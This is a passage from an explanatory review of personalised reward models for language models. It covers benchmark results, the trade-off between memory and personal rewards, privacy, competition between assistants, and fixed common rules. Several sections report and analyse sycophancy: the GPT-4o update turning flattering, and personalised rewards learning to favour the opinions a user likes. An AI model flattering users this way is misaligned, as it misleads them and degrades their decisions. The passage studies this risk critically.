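| Reddit summaries | 5 human raters | 49% | 27% | Slight |

The difference in accuracy between methods reached 36% where disagreement was strongest. Training a separate reward model for each person worked well, and P-RLHF, which also learns from other people's choices, improved on these separate models by up to 6%.

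The only real people in the comparison were the five raters of Reddit summaries, who benefited least. Their choices came from the project by Stiennon and colleagues, who had trained raters and kept those who agreed with the researchers. The simulated people, who benefited a lot, had perfectly consistent preferences. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether personalisation would help ordinary users a little or a lot.

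Personal-LLM includes one reward model that agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate reward model captured this model's preferences, P-RLHF captured them only partly, and a single reward model failed to capture them. Learning from other people's choices can therefore improve average accuracy while still serving an unusual person less well.

Dong and colleagues also gave each method 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from new people in Personal-LLM. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network to predict a person's choices from a few examples, performed nearly as well as separate reward models trained on the full data. Reusing the reward model of the most similar existing person was only slightly better than using a single reward model.

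Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at other tasks. The researchers took a model that already did well on tests of safety and reasoning, then continued training it on individuals' choices. Its accuracy on those tests fell by up to 20% with the simulated people's choices but hardly changed with the Reddit summaries. Personalisation itself may not be the cause, since further training on a narrow dataset can erode earlier abilities. Training the same model on the pooled choices would help separate the two explanations.

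### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of points the person asking wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them, and the reward model had to score the first answer higher.

Most of the reward models received no information about the person. Of these, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Personalised reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 49% and 68%. When Gemini 3 Flash received the person's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%.

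The low scores are weak evidence against personalised reward models. Each person in the test asked only one question, so methods designed to learn from repeated choices had to work without them. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers.

Ma and colleagues describe the two answers in each pair as equally good apart from personal fit, but their human evaluators also rated the rejected answers lower on general qualities. For questions about society, helpfulness ratings averaged 4.97 out of 5 for the preferred answers and 4.30 for the rejected ones. This difference may help explain why reward models with no information about the person did much better than chance. The researchers attribute the models' performance to an overlap between what individuals want and what people generally consider a good answer.

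The test was also only a rough guide to how useful a reward model would be. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among answers and to train small policies. The model with the lowest accuracy on the test produced the second-best results in both uses. The rank correlations between test accuracy and results were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two earlier tests but still weak.

### Instructions, memory and style settings

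Deployed assistants can adapt to users without a separate reward for each user. ChatGPT has custom instructions and memory, for example, and OpenAI promised a choice of personalities after the GPT-4o episode. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that many chatbots can remember earlier conversations and profile users in other ways, such as from their browser history. If the model receives this information as text, a single reward model can take it into account too.

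Whether this makes personal rewards unnecessary depends on how clearly the text describes what the person wants. In Personalized RewardBench, giving reward models an explicit list of the person's wishes nearly solved the problem. Giving them up to ten of the person's earlier questions and accounts of their situation generally made them less accurate than giving them no history. Accuracy recovered and often exceeded the no-history level when another model first turned this history into a list of likely wishes.

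These results favour clear instructions over a memory that only stores old conversations. Similarly, when Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model three of a person's most relevant past comparisons, its predictions were close to random guesses. They think a more capable model might do better.

Personal rewards could still help with tastes that people cannot put into words, such as how deep they like explanations to be. Instructions may also work less well after a model has been strongly trained towards one view, as Dierking and colleagues found. But a system could use comparisons to write a description of the user's tastes and give it to an ordinary model. The user could read and correct the description, which would be difficult with a list of 32 weights.

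### Scarce data

Few users will make enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Sharing features across users reduces this problem because only the weights have to be estimated from each person's comparisons. Freedman cites a 2025 study in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights.

People's inconsistency makes this harder. If someone picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, the majority of ten choices about length will go against their actual preference only about 2% of the time, counting half of the ties as errors. But if those ten choices have to cover length, tone, format and level of detail, each gets only two or three, so errors are more likely. Developers can keep adjusting the weights as the person makes more choices.

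Another option is to have AI predict most of a person's choices and ask the person about the rest. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a limited number of questions between people. Their method estimates how much each answer would improve the training labels and can prioritize people whom the labels represent badly. It rates the labels for each person from 0 to 1. In one of the main settings, the same small improvement counts almost five times as much for someone at 0.5 as for someone at 0.8.

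With this setting and extra weight for a chosen group, using real labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on real ones. The "people" were synthetic profiles, so the experiment doesn't show how well AI would predict actual users' choices.

### Privacy

A record of someone's choices can reveal their politics, religion or health. Developers can store a number instead of a name. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each person's weights could be learned locally while the shared features stay on central computers. P3L does not need to link the crowd's choices to individual raters.

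These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a person's weights are a profile of that person, and prompts can identify someone even without a name attached. Assistants that remember conversations have the same problem, and the text they store can reveal more than a short list of weights. Privacy is therefore a reason to limit what developers keep, but it doesn't clearly favour memory over personal rewards.

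### Flattery and isolation from other views

If a person tends to choose answers that agree with them, a personalised reward model will learn to score agreement highly. Barreto and colleagues warn that this could produce sycophancy, polarise opinions and create echo chambers. The GPT-4o update became sycophantic without any personalised reward, so a single reward model can have this problem too. But a personalised one could also learn which particular opinions a user likes to hear.

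Barreto and colleagues reply that choosing among answers from an ordinary model limits the damage. If all the candidates are accurate, the personal score can only affect things like style and emphasis. However, the score could still select the most flattering of 40 accurate answers, and the protection would be weaker if developers trained the policy itself on the personal reward. Developers could instead restrict the comparisons used for personalisation to pairs that differ only in style.

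A single default can also isolate people by rarely showing anyone a minority's view. Barreto and colleagues argue that personal rewards could help people with unusual views take part in public debate. Tests of personalised reward models measure how well the models predict or satisfy preferences at one point in time, so they cannot show whether people encounter fewer opposing views after months of use.

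Collina and colleagues argue theoretically for personalisation even when companies' interests differ from their users'. For example, a drug company's assistant might favour its own products. In their model, each user picks the assistant that serves them best. They prove that, if the companies' interests are varied enough that together they cover each user's interests, competition between personalised assistants gives every user results about as good as those from a fully aligned assistant with only the information all the companies share. Under the same condition, companies that must offer everyone the same assistant can all settle into providing no useful information.

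The proof assumes that users can tell which assistant is best for them. Flattery undermines this assumption, because a user may choose the most agreeable assistant even when another would lead to better decisions.

### Rules that stay the same for everyone

Reward features don't limit what a person can value. In tests by Barreto and colleagues, some simulated raters had negative weights on truthfulness, so they preferred the less truthful answer. The researchers used negative weights only to illustrate disagreement, and say that a real system should constrain the features, the weights or the language model to respect ethical norms and scientific consensus.

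A reward model can add a limited personal score to a common one. Suppose the common score covers accuracy and safety, and the personal score always lies between −1 and 1. Personal taste can then change the difference between two answers' total scores by at most 2 points. If a safe answer scores more than 2 points higher than a dangerous one on the common score, its total will be higher for every user. Developers can enforce absolute prohibitions by removing forbidden answers before calculating any personal score.

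The common score would still need a target, and people may disagree about that too. Developers could use personal reward models to generate the votes in a simulated election like the one Conitzer and colleagues propose. Freedman calls such a group of reward models a "jury". As values change, developers can add new members to the jury by collecting a small number of comparisons and fitting only those members' weights.

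Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and found that both the jury's members and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. So someone still has to choose the members and the rule.
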